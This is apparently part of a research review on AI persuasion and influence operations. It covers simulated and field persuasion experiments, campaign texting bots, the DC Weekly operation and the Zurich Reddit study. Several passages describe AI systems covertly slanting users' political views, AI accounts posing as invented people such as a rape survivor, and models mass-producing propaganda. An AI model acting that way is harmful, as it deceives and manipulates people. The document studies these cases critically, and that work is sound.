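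The value of a refusal therefore depends on how good the substitutes are. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four small models that run on widely available hardware. He gave them eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic commenter on the far right, and had them reply to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused.

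A judge model scored how well each reply matched the persona's style, tone and politics, and each model's median score was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. The choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model did, so an operator who lost access to one of these models could probably switch to another and get similar results. When the models had to answer a counterargument, the share of strongly ideological replies from far-left and far-right personas rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model.

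The absence of refusals is less surprising than it sounds, because voicing a political opinion is a milder request than spreading a false claim or recruiting for a terrorist group. One of the four tested models also served as the judge, so it scored its own replies along with the others, and no human checked the replies. Olejnik did not measure persuasion. In their 2025 experiments, which partly fill that gap, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small Llama model with extra training was at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

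Refusals can still prevent harm. Someone acting on impulse may give up after one refusal, and a model that refuses may be much better at the task than any that complies. Refusals also prevent more harm when developers act together. If ten equally good models would all write a piece of propaganda, one developer achieves little by making its model refuse, but all ten together could stop it, though they couldn't do much about capable open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

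### Persuading another model

A willing model may still be unconvincing. To estimate efficacy without recruiting people, some researchers have a second model play the target.

In the voting test from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), one model discusses a ballot measure, for instance on property tax or road funding, with OpenAI's o4-mini and tries to steer it to a randomly chosen side. After several rounds, o4-mini votes for or against the measure. The score is the share of votes that match the chosen side. Scores ranged from 56.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.2% for QwQ-32B, a fairly small reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

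Because the side is chosen at random, a model with no influence would score about 50%. Llama scored only about seven points above that. QwQ-32B scored close to the maximum, so the test could barely distinguish it from a more persuasive model.

Kowal and colleagues describe two earlier OpenAI games based on the same principle. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another model to say a keyword, and in MakeMePay, it tries to get the other model to donate money. These games are easy to score and repeat. But a model loses nothing by giving away imaginary money, and saying a keyword doesn't involve changing a belief.

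Shanghai AI Lab also directly compared simulated and human targets. It recruited 8,913 people, who rated proposals such as a ban on disposable plastics from 1 to 10, talked to a model that argued against their position, and rated the proposals again. The lab then repeated the test with o4-mini in place of the people, giving it starting opinions drawn from theirs. The persuading models shifted opinions at least slightly in the intended direction in 51% of conversations with people and 76% of those with o4-mini. The lab concluded that models can't directly stand in for people in risk assessments. It describes no control group, so some of the people counted in the 51% may have changed their answers anyway.

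Some models ranked very differently when the target was o4-mini instead of a person. GPT-4o came eighth out of nine with people, with a success rate of 43.5%, and second with o4-mini, at 89.5%. Across the nine models tested on both, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.5. A developer using the simulated test to choose the less persuasive of two models could easily pick the wrong one. Shanghai AI Lab is hopeful that researchers can adjust the simulated results, because results with the two kinds of target followed a similar trend. But adjusting only for o4-mini being easier to persuade would not correct the rankings.

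Even two simulated tests can rank the same models differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update from the same laboratory, tested ten newer models on simulated voters. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest success rate of the ten in the voting test, at 94.4%, and the lowest in the test with the 1–10 scale, at 82.2%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to hold its position under pressure. Claude 4 Sonnet moved the original Qwen by an average of 4.09 points but the retrained version by only 1.80. Claude was the same in both tests, so the score depends on the target as well as the persuader.

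Other researchers have studied what makes a simulated target realistic. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that models failed to reproduce people's starting opinions, and that their changes of opinion then differed significantly from people's. When the researchers supplied realistic starting opinions, the difference was no longer detectable for some models. This helps only at the beginning of a simulation, because the simulated opinions can drift away from human ones in later rounds.

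*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that leading models ranked differently as persuaders depending on the simulated target. An ordinary language model playing the target was too easily persuaded by a naive persuader, while a target with an explicit model of its beliefs changed its position less. Developers could check a target before relying on it, for example with the method in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which shows a model arguments that real people have already read and compares its response with the changes of mind those people confirmed.

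### Simulating a whole campaign

A conversation between two models doesn't test whether a message would reach its target, because the target receives every message. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an influence operation on an artificial social media platform, where a post has an effect only if someone sees it.

Each main simulation had 10,000 citizens, who posted, commented and followed one another. A further 1,000 accounts belonged to the campaign and received instructions from a hidden manager. The campaign had ten phases, including reconnaissance, writing messages, building up accounts, spreading posts and adapting to the results. Gemma 4 31B generated the behaviour of both citizens and campaigners.

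Every citizen had a score from 0 to 10 for an opinion such as trust in Russia. When a citizen saw a post, a judge model rated whether it was relevant, which side it favoured and how persuasive it was. A fixed rule then set the change in the citizen's score:

*change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × citizen's weight × repetition weight × topic rate × direction × judge's confidence*

The citizen's weight can make some people easier to influence than others. The repetition weight makes the same post count for less each time a citizen sees it, down to a minimum. The topic rate sets how easily opinions on each topic change.

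The researchers ran each simulation again without the campaign accounts or the manager, keeping the population, platform and rules the same. They then subtracted one result from the other:

*effect = average change with the campaign − average change without it*

Across 13 such pairs, the campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. In a separate set of 13 pairs, a campaign against public institutions lowered trust in them by 0.336 points. All three effects were statistically significant.

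Nobody can rerun a real election without the propaganda, but the researchers could rerun their simulation without it. Only the campaign differed between the two set-ups, so it caused the difference in results within the simulation.

The size of the difference, however, depends on the rule that the researchers chose. Suppose a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the citizen's trust in the source is 0.4, the judge's confidence is 0.8 and the topic rate is 0.1, with every other factor equal to 1. The post then changes the citizen's score by:

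0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 points

With a topic rate of 0.2, the same post would change it by 0.032 points. Doubling the rate throughout would roughly double the campaign's total effect, even with the same posts, accounts and audience. Running the simulation more times would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but it would not correct any error in the rate.

The larger effect on trust in public institutions is hard to interpret. About 90% of the posts that citizens saw in that simulation changed the citizens' scores, compared with about a third in the other simulation. The campaign against institutions may have been better, or its subject may have been easier for the judge to recognise and score.

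Other assumptions probably make the campaign look stronger than a real one. There was one campaign account for every ten citizens, which would be ten million fake accounts on a platform with 100 million users. About half the citizens interacted with the campaign's accounts. Olejnik and colleagues leave platform moderation and counter-campaigns to future work, so nobody tried to remove those accounts. The rule also has no term for forgetting, although most of the effect in the human experiments faded within months.

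The results also don't isolate what AI added, because the comparison run had no campaign and so corresponds to the "no message" baseline. To estimate the marginal effect of AI, the researchers would need a third run with a human-written campaign on the same budget, with fewer posts and slower replies.

Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Researchers could run it across a range of plausible topic rates from human experiments and see whether a conclusion holds throughout. For example, if halving the visibility of campaign posts always reduced the effect more than labelling them did, that finding would be useful even if the exact figures were unreliable.

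### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

The persuasiveness figure in IO Factory's rule is a model's rating of a post. Many automated tests rely on such ratings because they cost little, but a text can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind.

Ratings of persuasiveness can differ from actual changes in opinion, partly because readers tend to approve of arguments they already accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers rate one essay 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness, and their average support for its position rises from 85 to 86. They rate a second essay 5 out of 10, but their average support for its position rises from 40 to 48, eight times as much. To judge these effects from the text alone, a rater would have to guess what readers thought beforehand and what they would have thought without the essay.

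Models are also poor at judging degrees of persuasion. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue at different levels of intensity and had an evaluator model estimate the level from the text. The evaluator was right 86% of the time on the coarsest scale, but only 2% of the time on a scale with 100 levels, where it chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. Some of the errors may have occurred because GPT-4o didn't produce 100 distinguishable levels. A small difference between two such ratings is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, which is why the Attempt to Persuade Eval records only whether a model tried to persuade.

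People's own ratings of how persuasive an AI is can also be misleading. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants learned about language models by playing the part of one in training before an AI tried to persuade them. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the control group's, yet they rated the AI as slightly more persuasive, at 5.21 against 4.85. The difference in ratings narrowly missed statistical significance and may be due to chance. But people who had learned how the AI worked could plausibly have noticed its skill and been more careful as a result.

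A better test is to ask people for their views on the issue rather than their opinion of the text, as Goldstein and colleagues did with propaganda written by GPT-3. This still requires human participants, but a developer could first use automated ratings to discard the weakest texts.

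## Field experiments and the cost of reaching people

Most participants in the experiments so far had agreed to read a text or talk to a chatbot, usually for money. Outside a study, a campaign has to get people's attention first, and most people will ignore it. Researchers have run few field experiments on AI persuasion, so some of the evidence on this point comes from small advertising trials and campaign firms' own figures.

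### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller, in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, divided persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. The two chances multiply:

*chance of persuasion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received*

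Zaller's two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, roughly correspond to the share exposed and the effect per exposure in the campaign formula. He argued that people who are more likely to receive a message are often less likely to accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they reject more of them because they know more counterarguments. People who would be easier to persuade may never hear the message.

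When an experiment forces exposure, the chance that a participant sees the message is close to 100%. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is the easy part and getting someone's attention is much harder.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, starting with acceptance. In December 2024, they randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose his video because it had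 been very persuasive in an earlier study.

The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive. On an index of three immigration questions, each with a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people 0.36 points and the video 0.35. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who answered again, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. On the tuition question alone, both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 at the follow-up. Whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human made no detectable difference.

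A second experiment, with 5,267 people, used campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and added two issues, the minimum wage and transgender people's access to restrooms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the advertisements won over almost exactly the same share of people. On the five-point scale, the advertisements did better by 0.06 points.

The researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. In a second round, they offered $1 for a conversation and spent $264.35 on advertisements and gift cards. This time 102 people wrote at least one message, though only 73 wrote two or more. They calculated that a campaign could recruit people through Prolific, a paid-survey website, for about $2.39 per conversation.

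Running the chatbot cost about $0.05 per conversation, just over 1% of the $3.68 total for each unpaid conversation on Meta. Almost all the money was spent on finding people willing to talk. A free model would therefore have saved a campaign very little, but one that was twice as persuasive would have halved the cost of each person persuaded.

To get the cost per persuaded voter, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of a conversation by the effect that remained at the follow-up, which was 5 percentage points, or 0.05:

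- Unpaid conversations on Meta: $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74
- Paid conversations on Meta: $2.64 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $53
- Prolific: $2.39 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $48

For comparison, they priced YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners put the cost at about $50 per thousand showings, or $0.05 each. But the participants in the experiment had instructions to watch carefully, and people at home do not. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the laboratory effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, which cut the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05:

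$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

### Testing the comparison

The estimate of $48–74 per persuaded voter for chatbots, against $100 for advertisements, assumes that the chatbot's full laboratory effect survives in the field but only 1% of the advertisements' effect does. The table shows the cost if 1%, 14% or 100% of the effect survives.

| Method | Cost per showing or conversation | 1% survives | 14% survives | 100% survives |
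|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 | $1 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | $7,360 | $526 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | $5,280 | $377 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | $4,780 | $341 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues compared the 1% figure for advertisements with the 100% figures for chatbots. If both methods lose the same share of their effect, advertisements are 48 to 74 times cheaper. At the experts' median of 14%, for example, persuading one voter costs about $7 with advertisements and roughly $340–530 with a chatbot.

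The chatbot's effect may not need as large a discount as that of the advertisements. Advertisers pay for a showing even if the viewer has left the room, but the cost of a conversation already includes finding someone willing to reply. Still, the chatbot would probably keep less than 100% of its effect, because some conversations on Meta contained only one message from the user, and the researchers found that Prolific users engaged more readily than people from Meta. The exact discount for the chatbot hardly affects the ranking. Even if it kept its full effect, it would cost more than advertisements that kept just over 2% of theirs, and the median expert expected advertisements to keep almost seven times that share.

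Chen and colleagues chose 1% because real campaigns often persuade very few people and experts tend to be overconfident about what will persuade. They describe the calculation as a bounding exercise, and most of their assumptions favour the chatbot. For instance, they used $50 per thousand showings, although Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10. The $48–74 is therefore close to a best case for the chatbot. Quoting it without the assumptions, as Simon does when he describes AI persuasion as very cheap in theory, makes chatbots look more competitive than the evidence suggests.

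Newer models narrow the cost gap between chatbots and advertisements but do not close it. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots' immediate effect was 1.5 times that of an advertisement on immigration and 2.3 times the adjusted estimate for one on the minimum wage. With equal discounts and the same recruitment costs, advertisements would still be at least 20 times cheaper per persuaded voter.

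The conclusion that chatbots were hard to scale still holds. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and would persuade 21,000 of them if 1% of the effect remained, or 294,000 if 14% did. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade at most 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering payment, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, reaching 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people, even if the full effect remained.

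Chen and colleagues refer to these people as votes, but the experiment measured support for a tuition policy. Few people choose a candidate on that issue alone. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that the conversations that change the most opinions do not necessarily lead people to act.

The calculation also assumes that someone has to pay for each conversation. A company whose assistant already has millions of users doesn't have to, because people come to the assistant with their own questions.

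### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a preregistered field experiment on persuasion by an everyday AI assistant. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A control group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

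Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

Participants in this study were quite persuadable when a chatbot openly argued with them, but those who used one in the ordinary way hardly changed their minds. Paid volunteers may be easier to persuade than other people, but that can't explain the gap, because both groups were paid volunteers assigned at random. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

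The 0.034 is also a marginal effect, because the control group had a chatbot too. It measures what the covert instructions added to any influence an ordinary assistant already has.

The effect may be small because the policy seldom came up, the covert arguments were weaker, or people had forgotten the early ones by the end. Forgetting probably doesn't explain all of it. In the 2025 study of 19 models, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect.

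An effect this small is hard to measure precisely. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce the margin, but the true effect could still plausibly be zero or twice the estimate.

The average could also reflect a large effect on a few people. If 5% of users discussed the policy and the chatbot moved each of them as much as an open conversation would, the average effect would be about 1 percentage point. The risk would then rise whenever news coverage led more people to ask about the policy. If instead most users heard the arguments and barely changed their minds, news coverage would probably matter less.

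Kalla's chatbot argued about one policy, but a company could slant its assistant's answers on many. Moving opinion by 1 point on each of 20 policies would produce 20 changes of mind per 100 users. Among 100 million users, a 1-point shift on even one policy is a million people. These are extrapolations from one uncertain estimate, and they assume that nobody notices the slant. With that many users, journalists and rival companies would have many chances to find it.

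Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive with longer use, as people come to trust them. But people could also tire of hearing the same arguments, and eight weeks is too short to tell which is right.

The potential audience is large. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey. The post, from a research centre at Princeton, also gives preliminary results from an audit of ChatGPT. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 people in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions with the memory feature on and off. Two AI models then rated the answers for partisan slant without being told which were personalised.

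With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote made an outright recommendation. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Kalla's chatbot argued against its users' opinions, whereas this kind of slant is more likely to reinforce them. The audit measured only the answers, so it is unclear whether they influenced anyone.

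### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Kalla's participants had joined a study, unlike the people in the best-known covert experiment. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to answer posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. They did not tell the forum's users, although its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results.

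This was a serious ethical failure. People who came to the forum for honest disagreement became research subjects without their consent, and some discussed painful topics with a person who did not exist. Researchers can study covert persuasion with participants who have agreed to be in a study, concealing only the details and revealing them afterwards.

The results are also weak evidence. They come from an anonymous extended abstract that circulated through the website Retraction Watch, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the accounts' tactics. The abstract reported that AI comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human ones. It measured persuasion by "deltas", marks that users give to comments that have changed their view. Users give deltas publicly and may do so partly out of courtesy. Deltas also don't show how far a person's opinion moved or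 whether the change lasted.

The researchers randomized which kind of AI reply each post received, but not whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The human rate came from ordinary comments, many of them probably written quickly and with little effort. The invented identities also confound the comparison, because a human who lied about being a trauma victim might have earned more deltas too. People who post on ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, so even a sound result would apply to an unusually receptive audience.

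### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Text messages let a campaign approach people who have neither joined a study nor opened a chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns give texting companies speeches, press releases and policy positions for their chatbots to use. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says it has trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, a technique of long, sympathetic conversations, and that a second bot checks each answer before it goes out.

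Vector told CBS it had sent more than 3 million texts and held more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2% of texts. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court race, Convos messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to KSL. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

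The firms' figures count different things, so it helps to check what each rate refers to. The 5–10% response rate that Vector gave Javaid would mean 150,000 to 300,000 responses to 3 million texts, several times the number of conversations. Many of the responses that didn't become conversations may have been requests to stop or single-word replies.

Nobody has published the effect of these conversations on voters' opinions, but a rough calculation shows how much the number of people persuaded depends on the reply rate. If each conversation had the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, 35,000 conversations would persuade 1,750 people, or about one for every 1,700 texts. If only 14% of that effect lasted, the same conversations would persuade 245 people. Parsi's 400 conversations would persuade 20 people under the first assumption and about three under the second.

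A reminder to vote may raise turnout more than the offer of a chatbot conversation. In a national experiment during the 2018 midterms, text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points compared with no message, according to Northeastern Global News. That is 2.5 extra voters per thousand people texted, including those who ignored the message. If only 12 people in a thousand talk to a chatbot, the conversations would have to raise turnout among those 12 by about 21 percentage points to match it. A campaign can also send a reminder and offer a chat in the same text.

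Without AI, a few volunteers could probably have handled Parsi's 400 conversations, but 35,000 would have needed a large team. AI makes it cheap to answer voters who reply, but most voters still don't reply. Jessica Alter, of the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns, told CBS News that some people who would turn away a canvasser at the door are willing to talk to a chatbot. If so, chatbots would reach people whom canvassers can't.

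Vector says that 10–20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. It described a woman who told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, a story she said she had never shared with anyone. Campaigns can read the full transcripts, and Convos rates each voter's support from 0 to 100 so that the campaign knows whom to contact again. Parsi used his ratings to phone people who strongly disagreed with him. A campaign could therefore benefit from the information even if the chatbot persuaded nobody, and voters could lose privacy in a way that a measure of persuasion would miss.

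### How people react to AI outreach

The chatbot in Wisconsin introduced itself as a virtual assistant, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, and Parsi's campaign also told voters they were texting with a chatbot. Most states do not require this disclosure. If voters dislike automated campaigning, disclosure could reduce the number who reply or damage the campaign's reputation.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform people or persuade them. Participants rated their reactions on seven-point scales.

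People were about as willing to talk to the AI as to the human, with differences of 0.02 points in the United States and 0.03 in the United Kingdom, well within the margin of error. But they judged the AI outreach less acceptable, by 0.58 and 0.55 points respectively, and thought worse of the organisation behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points. They also said they would be more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. A campaign might therefore get as many conversations with AI but lose some goodwill among everyone who hears about it, including the large majority who never reply.

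Open attempts to persuade also put people off, whether the campaign used a human or an AI. People rated them as a greater threat to their freedom than offers of information, by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom. Using AI rather than a human changed that rating much less, by 0.19 and 0.27 points respectively. A campaign that offers only to answer questions, as in Wisconsin, avoids some of this reaction.

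The results gave some support to Alter's argument. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to AI, relative to a human, than other people did. In the United States, the same pattern was not statistically significant.

All of this concerned an imagined conversation, and people who say they would talk to a chatbot may still ignore its text. Opponents can also attack a chatbot's credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a short message calling ChatGPT biased against the reader's party made the chatbot 28% less persuasive.

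### The missing trial of AI canvassing

No randomised trial of the 2026 texting campaigns appears to be public. Chris Taylor, the candidate the Wisconsin chatbot supported, won easily, but we can't tell from the result whether the conversations helped her. The closest published work is *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the effect of a social media chatbot canvasser on prejudice against transgender people. It covers only that attitude, and a political campaign would also need to know about votes and turnout.

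Researchers have run large field trials of campaigns without chatbots. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes one by Kousser and colleagues, who selected about 148,000 voters around Houston who were likely to distrust elections. They randomly assigned about half to receive videos, texts, television spots and postcards about election safeguards. They then checked turnout for everyone and surveyed about 6,400 people on trust. The campaign did not increase trust. The comparison included people who ignored the messages, so it covered both of Zaller's steps.

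The same design would be very difficult to use for AI texts. If 1.2% of recipients have a conversation and each conversation has a 5-point effect, the average effect across everyone texted is about 0.06 percentage points. Researchers would need about 11 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, by the standard calculation and assuming opinion is evenly divided beforehand.

Researchers could run a more practical trial by waiting for voters to reply and then randomly assigning them to a persuasive chatbot or one that discusses a neutral topic. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,600 people per group, a small fraction of the 35,000 conversations Vector reported, but the study would need more to allow for people who don't answer a follow-up survey. Multiplying the result by the reply rate would give the average effect of the conversations on everyone texted. To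 estimate what AI adds, researchers could include a third group who talk to human volunteers.

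## Influence operations before and after they adopt AI

Researchers cannot randomly assign propagandists to use a chatbot, but they can compare an influence operation's output and success before and after it adopted one. If either changed at that point, AI may be the reason, though anything else that changed at the same time can distort the result.

### DC Weekly's switch to GPT-3

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University revealed that its journalists were invented and that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operators published false stories on the site because it looked independent, so that other people would repeat them. The site helped spread more than a dozen such stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands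 of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

The rest of the site was mostly ordinary news taken from other outlets, which made the site look real. Before 20 September 2023, the operators copied these articles word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. From that day on, the wording was new, but the articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere on the same day. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Wack and colleagues could therefore date the switch to AI without relying on software that estimates whether a text is AI-written.

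The researchers downloaded the site's posts before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have made the increase look larger.

Copying an article takes almost no effort, so easier writing probably doesn't explain the increase. AI may have helped more by letting the operators use sources they could not copy as they were. They began using the model to rewrite Fox News stories with the slant they wanted and to translate stories from Russian state media. Notes the model left in some articles mention instructions to favour Republicans and to be cynical about NATO. The operators also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose what to publish.

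The subjects the site covered also changed. Wack and colleagues used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how clearly each article mentioned a subject. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their measure is questionable because it looks at the mix of topics within each article rather than across the site. They calculated the entropy of each article's topics, which is 0 for a single topic and rises as the article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles became more mixed, but a site that covered a hundred subjects, one per article, would score 0. The new source sites covered more subjects than the old ones, which is better evidence of a wider range.

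To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. They measured agreement with each article's main point, largely as Goldstein and colleagues had done. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

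Ten articles per period is a small sample, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. Still, GPT-3's articles seem to have done about as well as the partisan ones the operators had been taking for free. For someone who read a single article, the marginal effect of AI was probably close to zero. Any gain came from publishing more articles, and Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read them. Most of the articles were there to make the site look real, so once it did, extra ones may have added little.

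### Other changes in autumn 2023

Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operation may have changed in other ways when it adopted AI. The two-month slowdown makes this more likely, because the operators may have been preparing a relaunch with new staff or more money as well as a new tool. In that case, some of the extra output would have come without GPT-3.

The change of sources is harder to classify. The extra articles from Fox News are part of AI's effect if AI made it possible to use Fox News, but not if the operators had already decided to use it and would have copied its stories without AI.

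Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch, and the war that followed gave every news site more violence to report. Wack and colleagues checked whether this explained the change in subjects by adjusting for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, and the increases in coverage of guns and crime remained. The number of articles could also have risen because there was more news, and this adjustment doesn't rule that out.

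They also tested for a jump in weekly output at the date of the switch, allowing for the trend on each side. This method can distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, but it can't separate the effect of the switch from that of another sudden change in the same week. Comparing DC Weekly with a second site would help, ideally one with similar content that kept copying articles by hand. If, hypothetically, that site published 1.5 times as much after September, the busier news would account for that increase, and AI would account for the remaining factor of about 1.6 at DC Weekly (2.4 ÷ 1.5).

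### Russian trolls in 2016 and election tweets in 2024

*Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compares tweets from about seven hours around a presidential debate in 2016 and another in 2024, instead of following one operation. Retweets fell from 40% of posts to 0.01%. In 2016, English posts on the same subject were nearly always identical, with an average word overlap of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2024, the average was 0.27. Cho and Yoon consider this consistent with propagandists using AI to write many versions of the same message.

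However, all 1,063 tweets from 2016 came from known Russian troll accounts, while the 132,923 from 2024 came from a general collection of tweets about the election. Many of the 2024 tweets were probably written by ordinary users, who would choose their own words. One large group was about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, which people would have posted about without any influence operation.

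In another group, as many as 26 posts appeared in the same second, which does look automated, but news outlets and advertisers automate their posts too. Cho and Yoon say they have not shown AI to be the cause. They also note that different teams collected the two datasets, and that people's habits on the platform changed in the eight years between them. Their results are therefore very weak evidence about influence operations, and DC Weekly remains the better case.

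### Interviews in Taiwan and India

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. In India, they spoke to political consultants, influencers and other content creators, and to journalists and fact-checkers. Deceptive fakes of politicians were rarer than the fact-checkers had expected. Creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly because they feared prosecution or damage to their reputation. One consultant said he had deliberately made an image of a candidate cartoonish, and that it still got the message across.

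AI was more useful for translating, turning text into video and varying the wording of posts. One influencer said that fact-checkers notice when many accounts post the same caption, and that ChatGPT supplied more variety than a hired writer would. Operators still paid people to post, because labour in India was cheap.

In Taiwan, defenders had long identified mainland Chinese operations by mistakes in converting simplified characters to the traditional ones that Taiwanese people use. AI helps operators avoid these mistakes. The founder of Taiwan AI Labs also described suspicious accounts that argued fluently in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum and in English about American politics.

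The interviews explain better than the DC Weekly data why people use AI, but they have gaps. In Taiwan, Daepp and colleagues interviewed only people who defend against propaganda, and these people have to infer from a post how it was made. The Indian creators described their own work, but had good reason not to mention anything illegal. The fieldwork also ended in June 2024, and models have improved greatly since.

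### Labour, volume, quality and style

Russia's Internet Research Agency gives some idea of how much labour an influence operation needed before AI. At its height during the 2016 election, a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The team also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups, so writing was only part of its work.

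With AI, one person can now do much of the writing for an influence operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person in rural Bangladesh who used Claude to produce at least 300 false news stories and 1,500 video headlines. A custom program requested the text in batches, and another script could schedule the videos a month ahead. But large operations still employ many people. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement told ChatGPT about a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

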